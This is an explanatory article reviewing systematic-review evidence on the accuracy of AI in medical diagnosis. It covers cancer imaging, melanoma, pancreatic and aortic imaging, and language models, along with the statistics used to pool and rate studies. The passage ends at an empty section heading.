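# What evidence reviews find about AI in medical diagnosis: accuracy, bias, governance and the case for cautious use

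## How is the accuracy of diagnostic AI measured, and what does an evidence review add?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medical diagnosis is the use of computer systems to detect or name a disease from a scan, a patient's record or a written account of symptoms. Researchers have published thousands of studies of these systems, and others have gathered the studies into systematic reviews, which search for all the research on one question and assess it by methods fixed in advance. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found 158 systematic reviews on cancer imaging alone published by June 2024. Most reviews of diagnostic AI conclude that it should assist clinicians, not replace them. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends on what the accuracy figures measure and what reviewers can do with figures from many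 studies.

### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. The reviews that Xu and colleagues collected mostly concerned ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging, along with mammography for breast cancer and dermoscopy, a magnified view of the skin, for skin cancer. A common design is the convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples which visual patterns go with a disease. Some classifiers score a single disease. Others sort skin lesions into seven diagnoses, and testers have to decide which of the seven count as a positive result.

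Prediction models use facts in the health record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, to estimate the probability of a health outcome. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic models, for diseases already present, from prognostic models, for future events. The prognostic tool QR4, for example, estimates a person's chance of having a cardiovascular event within ten years. Hospitals use similar models over much shorter periods to flag inpatients who are about to deteriorate, for instance from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Moons and colleagues call any strict distinction between AI and older statistical methods a false dichotomy.

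Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers typically give a model a written case and check whether its answer includes the correct diagnosis. The standard measures of test accuracy are harder to apply to these answers because they are text and often list several diseases. For example, if every case in the test set describes a patient with some disease, researchers can't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm about a healthy person.

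### The two-by-two table

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a test's results with those of a reference standard, a method whose results they treat as correct, such as a biopsy. Each patient's test result is then a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
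| Test negative | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, TN / (TN + FP). Both are calculated down the columns of the table, from people whose condition is known. A doctor who knows the test result but not the patient's condition needs to read along the rows. The positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), is the share of cleared people who don't.

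Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 10,000 people in a screening programme, where 1% have the disease, and on 10,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 30% do.

| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 2,700 |
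| False negatives | 10 | 300 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| False positives | 990 | 700 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 6,300 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 95.5% |

At 1% prevalence, the test flags 1,080 people and only 90 of them are ill, so eleven out of twelve positive results are false. At 30% prevalence, nearly four in five positive results from the same test are correct. The screening programme includes so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false positives than there are real cases.

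Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is 90% in both columns, so it does not show the difference between them. Even a test that gave everyone a negative result would score 99% in the screening programme, while missing every patient with the disease. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for such a test.

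Sensitivity and specificity are calculated without using prevalence, but they also tend to vary between populations. *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, explains that prevalence is often a proxy for other factors, such as disease severity and how far along the diagnostic pathway the patient has come. Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2013), in *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, give the example of a dementia questionnaire that may work well in general practice but fail in a mental health clinic, where many patients without dementia have the same symptoms.

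Measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard, the method used to establish the true diagnosis. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a March 2026 review by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, included only studies in which pathologists had examined the suspected melanomas under the microscope. For harmless-looking lesions, some studies used microscopy, while others used clinical follow-up or expert agreement. Few doctors would remove every ordinary mole for a study, so the true diagnosis is often less certain for harmless-looking lesions than for suspected melanomas.

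### Thresholds and the AUC

Most classifiers and prediction models produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Two studies in the melanoma review set it at 0.5. That number is arbitrary, and choosing a different one changes the results.

Suppose a model gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy people scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.35, the model flags all the ill patients and one healthy person, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 75%. At 0.65, it flags no healthy people but misses one ill patient, so sensitivity falls to 67% and specificity rises to 100%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which is a medical judgement.

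A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The seven people in the example form twelve pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill person scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

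The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient but incomplete. If the model's maker halved all seven scores, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but a hospital with its threshold at 0.5 would now flag nobody. A high AUC therefore does not show how many patients a system will miss at the threshold a hospital uses. It also does not measure calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 20% risk for each patient in a group, about one in five of them should have the disease.

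### How a systematic review proceeds

Researchers published 381 prognostic models for covid-19 in the first 15 months of the pandemic, according to a count that Moons and colleagues cite. No clinician could compare them all unaided, and anyone who picked a few could find support for almost any view. A systematic review is meant to prevent such selective use of evidence. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health evidence, lists the steps in order in its handbook for accuracy reviews: define the question, search for and select studies, collect the data, assess the studies for risk of bias, combine the results, present the findings and draw conclusions.

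The melanoma review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, for example, compared dermatologists using dermoscopy with AI applied to the same kind of image in adults with suspicious skin lesions. The reviewers included only prospective studies, in which researchers assess patients as they come in instead of using stored images, and required at least 20 confirmed melanomas per study. They searched four databases and found 308 records, of which 176 remained after they removed duplicates and work that had not been peer reviewed. Two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 24 papers in full. Eleven met the criteria, and five of the 13 rejected papers had too few melanomas. The same two reviewers extracted the figures separately. Where a paper did not report sensitivity or specificity, they calculated it from the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

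Reviewers also register a protocol, a public plan of their methods, so readers can check whether they changed those methods after seeing the results. This safeguard works best when the protocol is registered before the search. The melanoma team registered its protocol on 21 July 2025, twelve days after the closing date of its search.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy are harder to find than drug trials. Reviewers can find trials by searching for the word "randomised", but no single term picks out accuracy studies, and Leeflang and colleagues note that reviewers often screen thousands of titles to find a handful of relevant papers. Reviewers also can't easily tell which studies are missing. In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues pointed out that accuracy studies were not formally registered, so researchers could leave disappointing results unpublished and reviewers might never know the studies existed.

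### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies, essentially by taking a weighted average. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook on treatments, describes the simplest version. Reviewers multiply each study's estimate by a weight, add up the products and divide by the sum of the weights. The weight is one divided by the square of the estimate's standard error, so large, precise studies count for more. This "fixed-effect" method usually assumes that all the studies measure one true value. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true value varies around a mean from study to study. That assumption is nearly always more believable for diagnostic AI, because studies use different software, scanners and patients.

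Reviews of accuracy studies need more than a separate average for each measure, because sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions as the threshold changes. For example, two hospitals might test the same system at different thresholds. The hospital with the low threshold finds a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while the one with the high threshold finds 60% and 95%. Averaging each measure separately gives 77.5% for both, which matches neither hospital's results and understates the system's accuracy. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two would give about 83% for both measures.

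Statisticians therefore model sensitivity and specificity jointly, to allow for the correlation between them across studies. The bivariate model estimates the average of each, but this pair of averages has a clear meaning only if the studies used a common threshold. Where thresholds differ, a hierarchical summary ROC model estimates the whole curve along which the studies lie. Leeflang and colleagues report that the two models are mathematically equivalent. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues instead took simple averages of each measure and drew their summary curve with an older regression method, so their pooled figures describe the eleven studies more than they estimate the accuracy another clinic would see.

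Study results always differ somewhat by chance, and heterogeneity is the variation beyond that. Reviewers usually report it as I-squared, the percentage of the variability between results that comes from real differences between studies. Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide in which 0% to 40% might not matter and 75% to 100% is considerable heterogeneity. However, they intend it for randomised trials of treatments, and they warn against fixed cut-offs even for those.

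I-squared is easy to misread because it is a proportion. Its formula is Tau² / (Tau² + SE²), where Tau is the standard deviation of the true values across studies and SE is the typical chance error within a study. If true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, I-squared is 50% for small studies with a chance error of 5 points each, but 96% for large studies with an error of 1 point. A very high I-squared, which is common among studies with thousands of images, is therefore evidence that the true values differ, but not a measure of how much.

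The prediction interval gives the size. It is the range in which the result of a new, similar study would be expected to fall, and its formula adds the scatter between studies to the uncertainty about the mean:

M ± t × √(Tau² + SE(M)²)

Here M is the pooled mean, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. For twenty of the large studies just described, with a mean sensitivity of 85%, the confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the mean alone, runs from about 83% to 87%, and the prediction interval runs from about 74% to 96%. (Statisticians do the real calculation on a transformed scale so that the limits cannot pass 100%.) With 200 studies, the confidence interval would shrink to less than one percentage point either side of the mean, but the prediction interval would still extend about ten points either way, because the differences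 between hospitals would remain. The prediction interval is therefore more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system.

Prediction intervals assume that the true values follow a bell curve, and with few studies they can be far too wide or too narrow. Deeks and colleagues encourage using them when there are about five or more studies. Reviewers may also choose not to pool results at all. Xu and colleagues judged the reviews in their collection too different from one another to pool, and summarised them in words and ranges.

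### Rating the evidence

Averaging flawed studies can produce a number that looks precise but is still flawed, so reviewers rate each study's risk of bias, the danger that flaws in its design distort its result. For studies of tests, most reviewers have used the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2*, a 2011 checklist with four domains: how the study selected patients, how it ran the test, what reference standard it used, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes questions about whether researchers enrolled patients consecutively or at random, and whether they fixed the threshold in advance. These matter because a study that compares obvious cases with healthy volunteers leaves out the doubtful patients on whom a test is most likely to fail, and a threshold chosen after the results are known will be the one that happened to suit that study's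 patients.

In February 2026, Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published a successor, *Quadas-3*. Reviewers using it first describe an ideal accuracy trial for their question, then rate each accuracy estimate against that ideal, whereas the older tool gave one rating to the whole study. Nearly all existing reviews of diagnostic AI predate *Quadas-3*.

PROBAST, published in 2019, does the same job for prediction models, with 20 questions about participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Moons and colleagues replaced it in March 2025 with PROBAST+AI, which has 16 questions on how developers built a model and 18 on how researchers evaluated it.

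Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence, rather than a single study, from very low to high. The rating describes how far a reader can trust that the true accuracy lies close to the pooled result, or on one side of a chosen limit. Reviewers lower it for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (patients or tests that differ from those in the question), imprecision and signs of unpublished results. The starting rating depends on study design. According to the protocol *Diagnostic accuracy of growth hormone stimulation tests for growth hormone deficiency*, evidence starts at high certainty if most studies recruited all participants through the same entry criteria, and at low if they recruited ill and healthy people separately.

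Reviewers often present the certainty rating beside a table of expected results. *Diagnostic accuracy of prenatal imaging for the diagnosis of congenital Zika syndrome*, a review from outside AI, gives these results for 1,000 patients at several prevalences. At 2% prevalence, the scans would produce 16 true positives and 29 false positives; at 15%, they would produce 123 and 25. The reviewers rated the certainty as very low, and the wide confidence interval around the 29 false positives, from 0 to 284, supports that rating.

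An umbrella review is a systematic review of systematic reviews. It can cover a whole field, as the one by Xu and colleagues does for cancer imaging, but it may count a primary study several times if several of the reviews include it. Reviewers measure this overlap with the corrected covered area, (N − r) / (r × c − r), where r is the number of distinct studies, c is the number of reviews, and N is the total number of inclusions, counting repeats. If three reviews have 60 inclusions from 40 distinct studies, the overlap is 20/80, or 25%. Jodalli, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection*, class anything above 15% as very high. Their paper swaps the definitions of r and c, so the formula as printed would not give zero for reviews with no studies in common.

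Every layer of synthesis also adds delay. The melanoma review appeared in March 2026, but it pooled accuracy results for AI systems from papers published between 2021 and 2023. An umbrella review adds further delay because it summarizes existing reviews. The delay hardly matters for a drug that stays the same for decades, but it matters for AI because developers replace models within months.

### Two meanings of bias, and two ways to use AI

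The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature, which Moons and colleagues define separately. Risk of bias concerns the study, where a systematic error in estimating a model's performance may make the model look better or worse than it is. Algorithmic bias concerns the model, whose outputs benefit or disadvantage some groups of people without a justified reason. In diagnosis, a plainer name for this is unequal performance, meaning systematically worse results for some groups of patients. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. A study with a low risk of bias may show that a system misses more cancers in women than in men, while a poor study may report equal results only because it included too few women to detect a difference. "Discrimination" also has a technical sense here. It is a desirable property, the ability of a model to separate people with the disease from people without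 it, and is measured by the AUC.

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on whether a clinician reviews the AI's output. In augmentation, AI informs a clinician, who makes the decision. In autonomous use, the AI's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. A study of AI alone is directly relevant to autonomous use. To evaluate augmentation, researchers have to test the clinician and the system together. The clinician may overrule correct advice or accept wrong advice, so their combined accuracy cannot be inferred from the accuracy of each alone. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues therefore reported separately on dermatologists alone, AI alone and dermatologists with AI.

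A hospital can let the system clear the patients with the lowest scores and send everyone else to a clinician. The system then works autonomously for the patients it clears, so nobody reviews its false negatives. In the screening example at 1% prevalence, it would clear 8,920 of 10,000 people without a clinician's review, including ten who are ill.

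## How accurately does AI read medical images?

By 2019, deep learning systems and health professionals had scored about equally when tested on the same patients, but few studies had made this comparison. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies comparing the two, selected from 31,587 records. Only 25 used external validation, which means testing the AI on patients from places or periods not used to build it, and only 14 of those had professionals read the same sample. Across these 14 studies, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for AI and 90.5% for professionals.

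Both sides need to be tested on the same sample, because otherwise the side with the easier cases will look better. Even these 14 comparisons may favour one side, since Liu and colleagues took the most accurate result from each study, which helps whichever side made more attempts. Results also varied widely around the averages. Among the 69 studies with usable figures, the sensitivity of AI ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

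*Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* (Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2021) collected 503 studies and pooled them by specialty. The AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 to 1 for three eye diseases, 0.86 to 0.94 for lung nodules and lung cancer, and 0.87 to 0.91 for breast cancer. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, AI that read photographs of the back of the eye had a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. Yet where researchers reported a positive predictive value, it averaged only 39%, so most positive results were false. For most of the pooled figures, results varied between studies far more than chance would explain (I-squared above 90%).

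### Cancer, organ by organ

The umbrella review by Xu and colleagues gives the broadest view of cancer imaging. It covers 158 systematic reviews, 77 of which pooled their results. The table shows the lowest and highest pooled figures for five cancers.

| Cancer | Meta-analyses | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 9 | 90–95% | 80–93.8% |
| Pancreas (ultrasound from inside the gut) | 5 | 90.4–93% | 84–95% |
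| Breast | 8 | 75.4–92% | 83–90.6% |
| Ovary | 4 | 75–94% | 75–94% |
| Lung | 6 | 77% in one, above 84% in five | mostly 65–80% |

AI's specificity is lowest for lung cancer, at 65% to 80%, so it would wrongly flag 200 to 350 of every 1,000 people whose lung nodules are benign.

These ranges are narrower than the range of individual study results because each meta-analysis averaged the results of its studies. In the reviews of prostate cancer, sensitivity ranged from 22% to 100% and specificity from 6% to 100%. In one meta-analysis that Xu and colleagues describe as well structured, the pooled sensitivity was 81.5%, with a confidence interval from 41% to 99%. That interval is so wide that a hospital can't tell from the average whether AI would find most prostate cancers or miss most of them.

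Results for bladder cancer look more consistent, with a sensitivity of 82% (I-squared 33%) and a specificity of 81% (I-squared 41%). But that meta-analysis covered eight studies with only 860 patients, and small studies tend to produce a low I-squared.

### Why good reviews can contain weak evidence

Xu and colleagues rated 127 of the 158 reviews (80%) as high quality and the rest as medium. They then used GRADE to rate the certainty of 139 pooled results.

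| Certainty of evidence | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 5.0% |
| Moderate | 52 | 37.4% |
| Low | 65 | 46.8% |
| Very low | 15 | 10.8% |

The two ratings measure different things. Xu and colleagues rated the reviews with a checklist from the Joanna Briggs Institute (JBI), which develops methods for evidence reviews. The checklist's 11 criteria concern the reviewers' own work, such as whether they asked a clear question and searched properly. Reviewers can meet all 11 and still find only small, retrospective studies from single hospitals, which lower the result's GRADE rating for certainty. Readers can therefore have reasonable confidence in 59 of the pooled figures, but little or very little in the other 80.

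Certainty also varied by type of cancer. Xu and colleagues rated it moderate for 14 of 20 results on head and neck cancers, low for six of eight on lung cancer, and low or very low for three quarters of those on skin cancer.

The JBI checklist may also be lenient. Xu and colleagues used it to rate 158 reviews and placed none below medium quality, although only 66 had at least two people independently assess the quality of the primary studies. They chose it because the most widely used alternative, AMSTAR 2, was not designed for reviews of diagnostic tests. Reviewers using other tools have been harsher. Jodalli and colleagues applied AMSTAR 2 to 15 reviews of AI for oral cancer and had high confidence in only three. In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) applied ROBIS to 37 reviews of skin cancer and judged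 ten to be at low risk of bias and 22 at high risk. The three groups assessed different sets of reviews, so the choice of tool may explain only part of the gap.

### Melanoma: similar averages, different errors

Most of the studies in these reviews were retrospective, but the melanoma review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues covered 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists had a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% (95% confidence interval 67.5% to 88.1%) and a specificity of 75.2% (63.3% to 84.3%). AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% (63.6% to 94.5%) and a specificity of 75.6% (64.5% to 85.6%). Only one study tested dermatologists with AI help.

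The reviewers found no significant difference between the average performance of AI and that of dermatologists, mostly measured in different groups of patients, and concluded that AI performs at the level of dermatologists. To show that the two are equivalent, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then rule it out. These intervals are wide enough that AI could be clearly better or clearly worse than dermatologists.

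The average for AI, which combines ten results from five studies, also describes none of the systems well. One algorithm found 92 of 95 melanomas but wrongly flagged 318 of 508 other lesions. Another found only 9 of 55 melanomas but wrongly flagged just 2 of 117 other lesions. Four of the ten results come from a single study of a system called DERM, which tested two versions at two clinics and found a sensitivity of 95% or more each time. The other six results average about 69% for sensitivity and 79% for specificity.

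In nine of the 11 studies, researchers included only lesions that were pigmented or already considered suspicious. The DERM study is the only one of the five AI studies that did not preselect lesions this way. Its high sensitivity is therefore encouraging, but its researchers relied on a clinical assessment instead of a biopsy for some lesions that looked harmless. A melanoma that doctors missed could have counted as a correct negative.

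Three studies, led by Menzies, MacLellan and Winkler, had dermatologists and AI assess the same lesions. Two of them tested two algorithms each.

| Study | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Sensitivity: AI | Specificity: dermatologists | Specificity: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies (experts) | 61.8% | 50.9% and 16.4% | 85.5% | 94.0% and 98.3% |
| MacLellan | 96.6% | 88.1% and 83.1% | 29.3% | 78.8% and 75.3% |
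| Winkler | 84.2% | 81.6% | 72.1% | 88.9% |

In every comparison, AI raised fewer false alarms and missed more melanomas. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues describe its sensitivity as comparable, but in that passage they leave out the algorithm that found 16.4% of melanomas. They suggest that dermatologists recommend a biopsy when in doubt, which would amount to a lower decision threshold. If so, the figures reflect a difference in threshold as much as in skill, and lowering the AI's threshold would have narrowed the gap. The 29.3% in MacLellan's study is also artificially low, because the researchers counted a recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma.

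### A more realistic mix of skin lesions

All the AI systems in the melanoma review were convolutional neural networks. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, JAMA Dermatology, July 2026) compared an early network of this kind with PanDerm, a foundation model, which developers train on a large and varied collection of images before adapting it to particular tasks. The researchers deliberately included rare and atypical lesions and images of uneven quality among the 1,117 cases. In all, 652 physicians took tests of 100 cases, choosing among nine diagnostic categories.

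| Reader | Correct diagnosis out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Early convolutional neural network | 56.7% |

The most experienced dermatologists outperformed every AI system, but PanDerm came within two percentage points of them. It matched physicians with three to ten years of experience and did better than those with less. Whether AI "matches dermatologists" therefore depends on their experience, and the melanoma review doesn't show this difference because it groups experts and novices together. The answer also depends on the age of the AI. PanDerm was correct 15.5 percentage points more often than the early network, so reviews that cover only the older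 type may understate what current systems can do.

The ranking changed when the researchers asked only whether each lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that PanDerm then had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%, compared with 0.65 and 65% for physicians. Because balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, these figures imply that PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70%, so it missed around three in ten malignant lesions. They also imply a sensitivity of about 65% for physicians, but Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) states that physicians were more sensitive than PanDerm. Both outlets report that the most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

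PanDerm performed worse when given extra information. Anriot and colleagues attribute this partly to clinical photographs that were more complex than those in its training data. Both versions also failed to identify some acral melanomas, which grow on the palms and soles and under the nails. The test was limited because most of the physicians were French and most of the patients were of European ancestry. The cases also included a disproportionate number of rare lesions, so the test does not show how often the physicians or the AI would err in an ordinary clinic, where most lesions are common and harmless.

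### Skin cancer outside the specialist clinic

The umbrella review by Sollis and colleagues, a preprint, groups the evidence by where the AI would be used. For dermoscopy in specialist clinics, pooled sensitivity for melanoma was 82% to 91%, similar to that of dermatologists. For smartphone apps that people use on themselves, sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0% to 98%, and the apps often could not evaluate the melanomas they were tested on. Both reviews of these apps concluded that people can't rely on them.

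The larger of two reviews covered 272 studies and found that AI had a sensitivity of 84.2% for melanoma but only 60.3% for squamous cell carcinoma, another common skin cancer. Only two of the 272 studies came from settings where cancer is as rare as it is in general practice. Research has concentrated on melanoma, which makes up less than 2% of skin cancers but was the only subject of 15 of the 37 reviews.

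High sensitivity can also come with many false alarms. Sollis and colleagues give the example of multispectral imaging, which photographs the skin at several wavelengths and had a sensitivity of 92.9% but a specificity of 43.6%. Among 1,000 lesions, 200 of them melanomas, it would miss 14 melanomas and wrongly flag 451 other lesions.

Xu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 77.1%, compared with 79.8% and 73.6% for clinicians. Sollis and colleagues report the same four figures, from a meta-analysis by Salinas and colleagues, as the accuracy of clinicians with and without AI help. Salinas and colleagues set out to compare AI with clinicians, so the umbrella review by Sollis and colleagues probably mislabels the figures.

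### Pancreas and aorta: higher scores for AI

AI has clearly outscored clinicians in a few tasks. One is telling pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis, which is hard to do on a scan but important, since cancer may need surgery while inflammation usually responds to drugs. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of this task, eight of which tested AI and clinicians on the same data. AI had a sensitivity of 88% (85% to 91%) and a specificity of 88% (85% to 90%), while clinicians had a sensitivity of 77% (66% to 85%) and a specificity of 80% (71% to 87%).

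This result is better than parity, but the task was narrower than diagnosing pancreatic cancer. Every patient had either cancer or pancreatitis, so the studies do not show whether AI would notice a tumour in someone with vague stomach pain. In 25 of the 28 studies, the AI was of a type that usually needs a person to outline the suspicious area first, at least in part. The software then calculates features such as texture and classifies the lesion, so it did not have to find the lesion itself.

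The design of the studies may also have favoured AI. Twenty-five were retrospective, and researchers in 24 had removed poor-quality images, which a clinician would still have to interpret. From the eight direct comparisons, Lu and colleagues pooled 32 sets of AI results and 14 from clinicians. They treated multiple results from the same study as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. They also didn't use paired statistical tests, which account for AI and clinicians having read images from the same patients. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI can't yet be regarded as superior to clinicians.

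*Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compared AI with 13 clinicians in four studies of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. AI had a sensitivity of 93%, compared with 79% for clinicians, and a specificity of 89%, compared with 92%. In an emergency, missing fewer tears would be worth slightly more false alarms. But with so few studies, the confidence interval for the clinicians' AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, ran from 0.18 (worse than chance) to 1.00 (perfect).

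### One threshold, two results

Large studies with external validation have become more common since 2019, and they show that similar accuracy can lead to different care. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) describes SCARLET-1, a retrospective study of 21,252 men. The researchers trained a system on 18,471 MRI scans and tested it on three outside groups, where its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89. They conclude that it performed comparably to standard radiology readings.

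The researchers then applied a high-specificity threshold to two groups of men from screening studies. In one group, AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the other, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital could not have predicted from the AUC which result it would get.

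### General-purpose models

The systems described so far were built for particular medical images. Patients and clinicians also show scans to general-purpose chatbots, which have done much worse than radiologists on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five leading models on 50 expert-level cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

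The gap soon narrowed. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from CRASH Lab, which created the test, reports a score of 51% for a newer Google model on the same cases. The lab chose cases that radiologists find difficult, so these percentages don't estimate accuracy on everyday scans. Developers have since released newer models.

The team's second version of the test also records each model's stated confidence and lets it decline to answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. A clinician therefore could not have used their stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

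## How accurately do language models diagnose?

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 and found that language models' answers matched the known diagnosis in an average of 52.1% of cases (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Researchers tested GPT-4 most often, in 54 studies, followed by its predecessor GPT-3.5, in 40.

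Only 17 of the 83 studies also tested physicians. In the table, a positive number means the physicians were more accurate than the AI.

| Physicians | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

As in the melanoma review, AI and non-experts appear about equally accurate, but the interval is too wide to establish that they are. The evidence for a gap between AI and experts is stronger, since even the lower end of that interval favours the experts.

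Results for individual models are less certain. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than experts, while two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were not. But GPT-4o appeared in only two studies and Claude 3 Opus in four, so Takita and colleagues may have had too little data to detect a gap.

Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown training data. In 38 studies, researchers used fewer than 50 cases. If a model gets half of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could be from about 28% to 72%. In 25 studies, it was unclear whether the training data included the test cases, because the model's developer had not disclosed that data. A model trained on a case report and its solution may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Takita and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which usually means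 that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. The review's results changed little when they looked only at the studies with a low risk of bias.

### What one average can and can't describe

The 52.1% figure combines more than 30 models, 17 medical specialties and two question formats. Most researchers asked for an answer in free text, but in 15 studies the model chose from a list, which is easier. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a list and 45% without one. The same model would average about 50% if 15% of the questions came with a list, and 62.5% if half of them did.

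The factors that Takita and colleagues examined explained only 45% of the variation between studies, so a new test of a particular model could easily give a result far outside the narrow interval around the 52.1% average. The average also doesn't measure false alarms.

A review of a single field, such as cancer care, could find a higher average accuracy because it covers different cases or a different mix of models. A higher average would therefore not show that the models were better at diagnosing cancer than other diseases.

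The average supports the conclusion that the typical language model researchers had tested by June 2024 was much less accurate than an expert physician, and wrong too often for anyone to rely on its answer alone.

### From exam questions to live patients

Researchers test language models in several ways, and the same percentage means something different in each.

| Test | What the model receives | What the test leaves out |
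|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A short summary and a list of possible answers | Thinking of the diagnosis unprompted |
| Written case | A full account of the case, prepared by a clinician | Deciding what to ask and which tests to order |
| Simulated consultation | A brief opening, then answers to its own questions | Patients who forget, misunderstand or keep things back |
| Stored patient record | The notes and results that clinicians collected | Collecting the information |
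| Live patient | Whatever the patient and staff provide at the time | Little, if researchers later confirm the diagnosis |

Exam questions no longer distinguish good models from better ones. In The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says AI has become very good at passing all the exams. He adds that no patient ever came to him "with a nice summary". Whoever writes such a summary has already done a large part of the diagnosis by deciding which of the patient's complaints matter.

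### Ordering tests step by step

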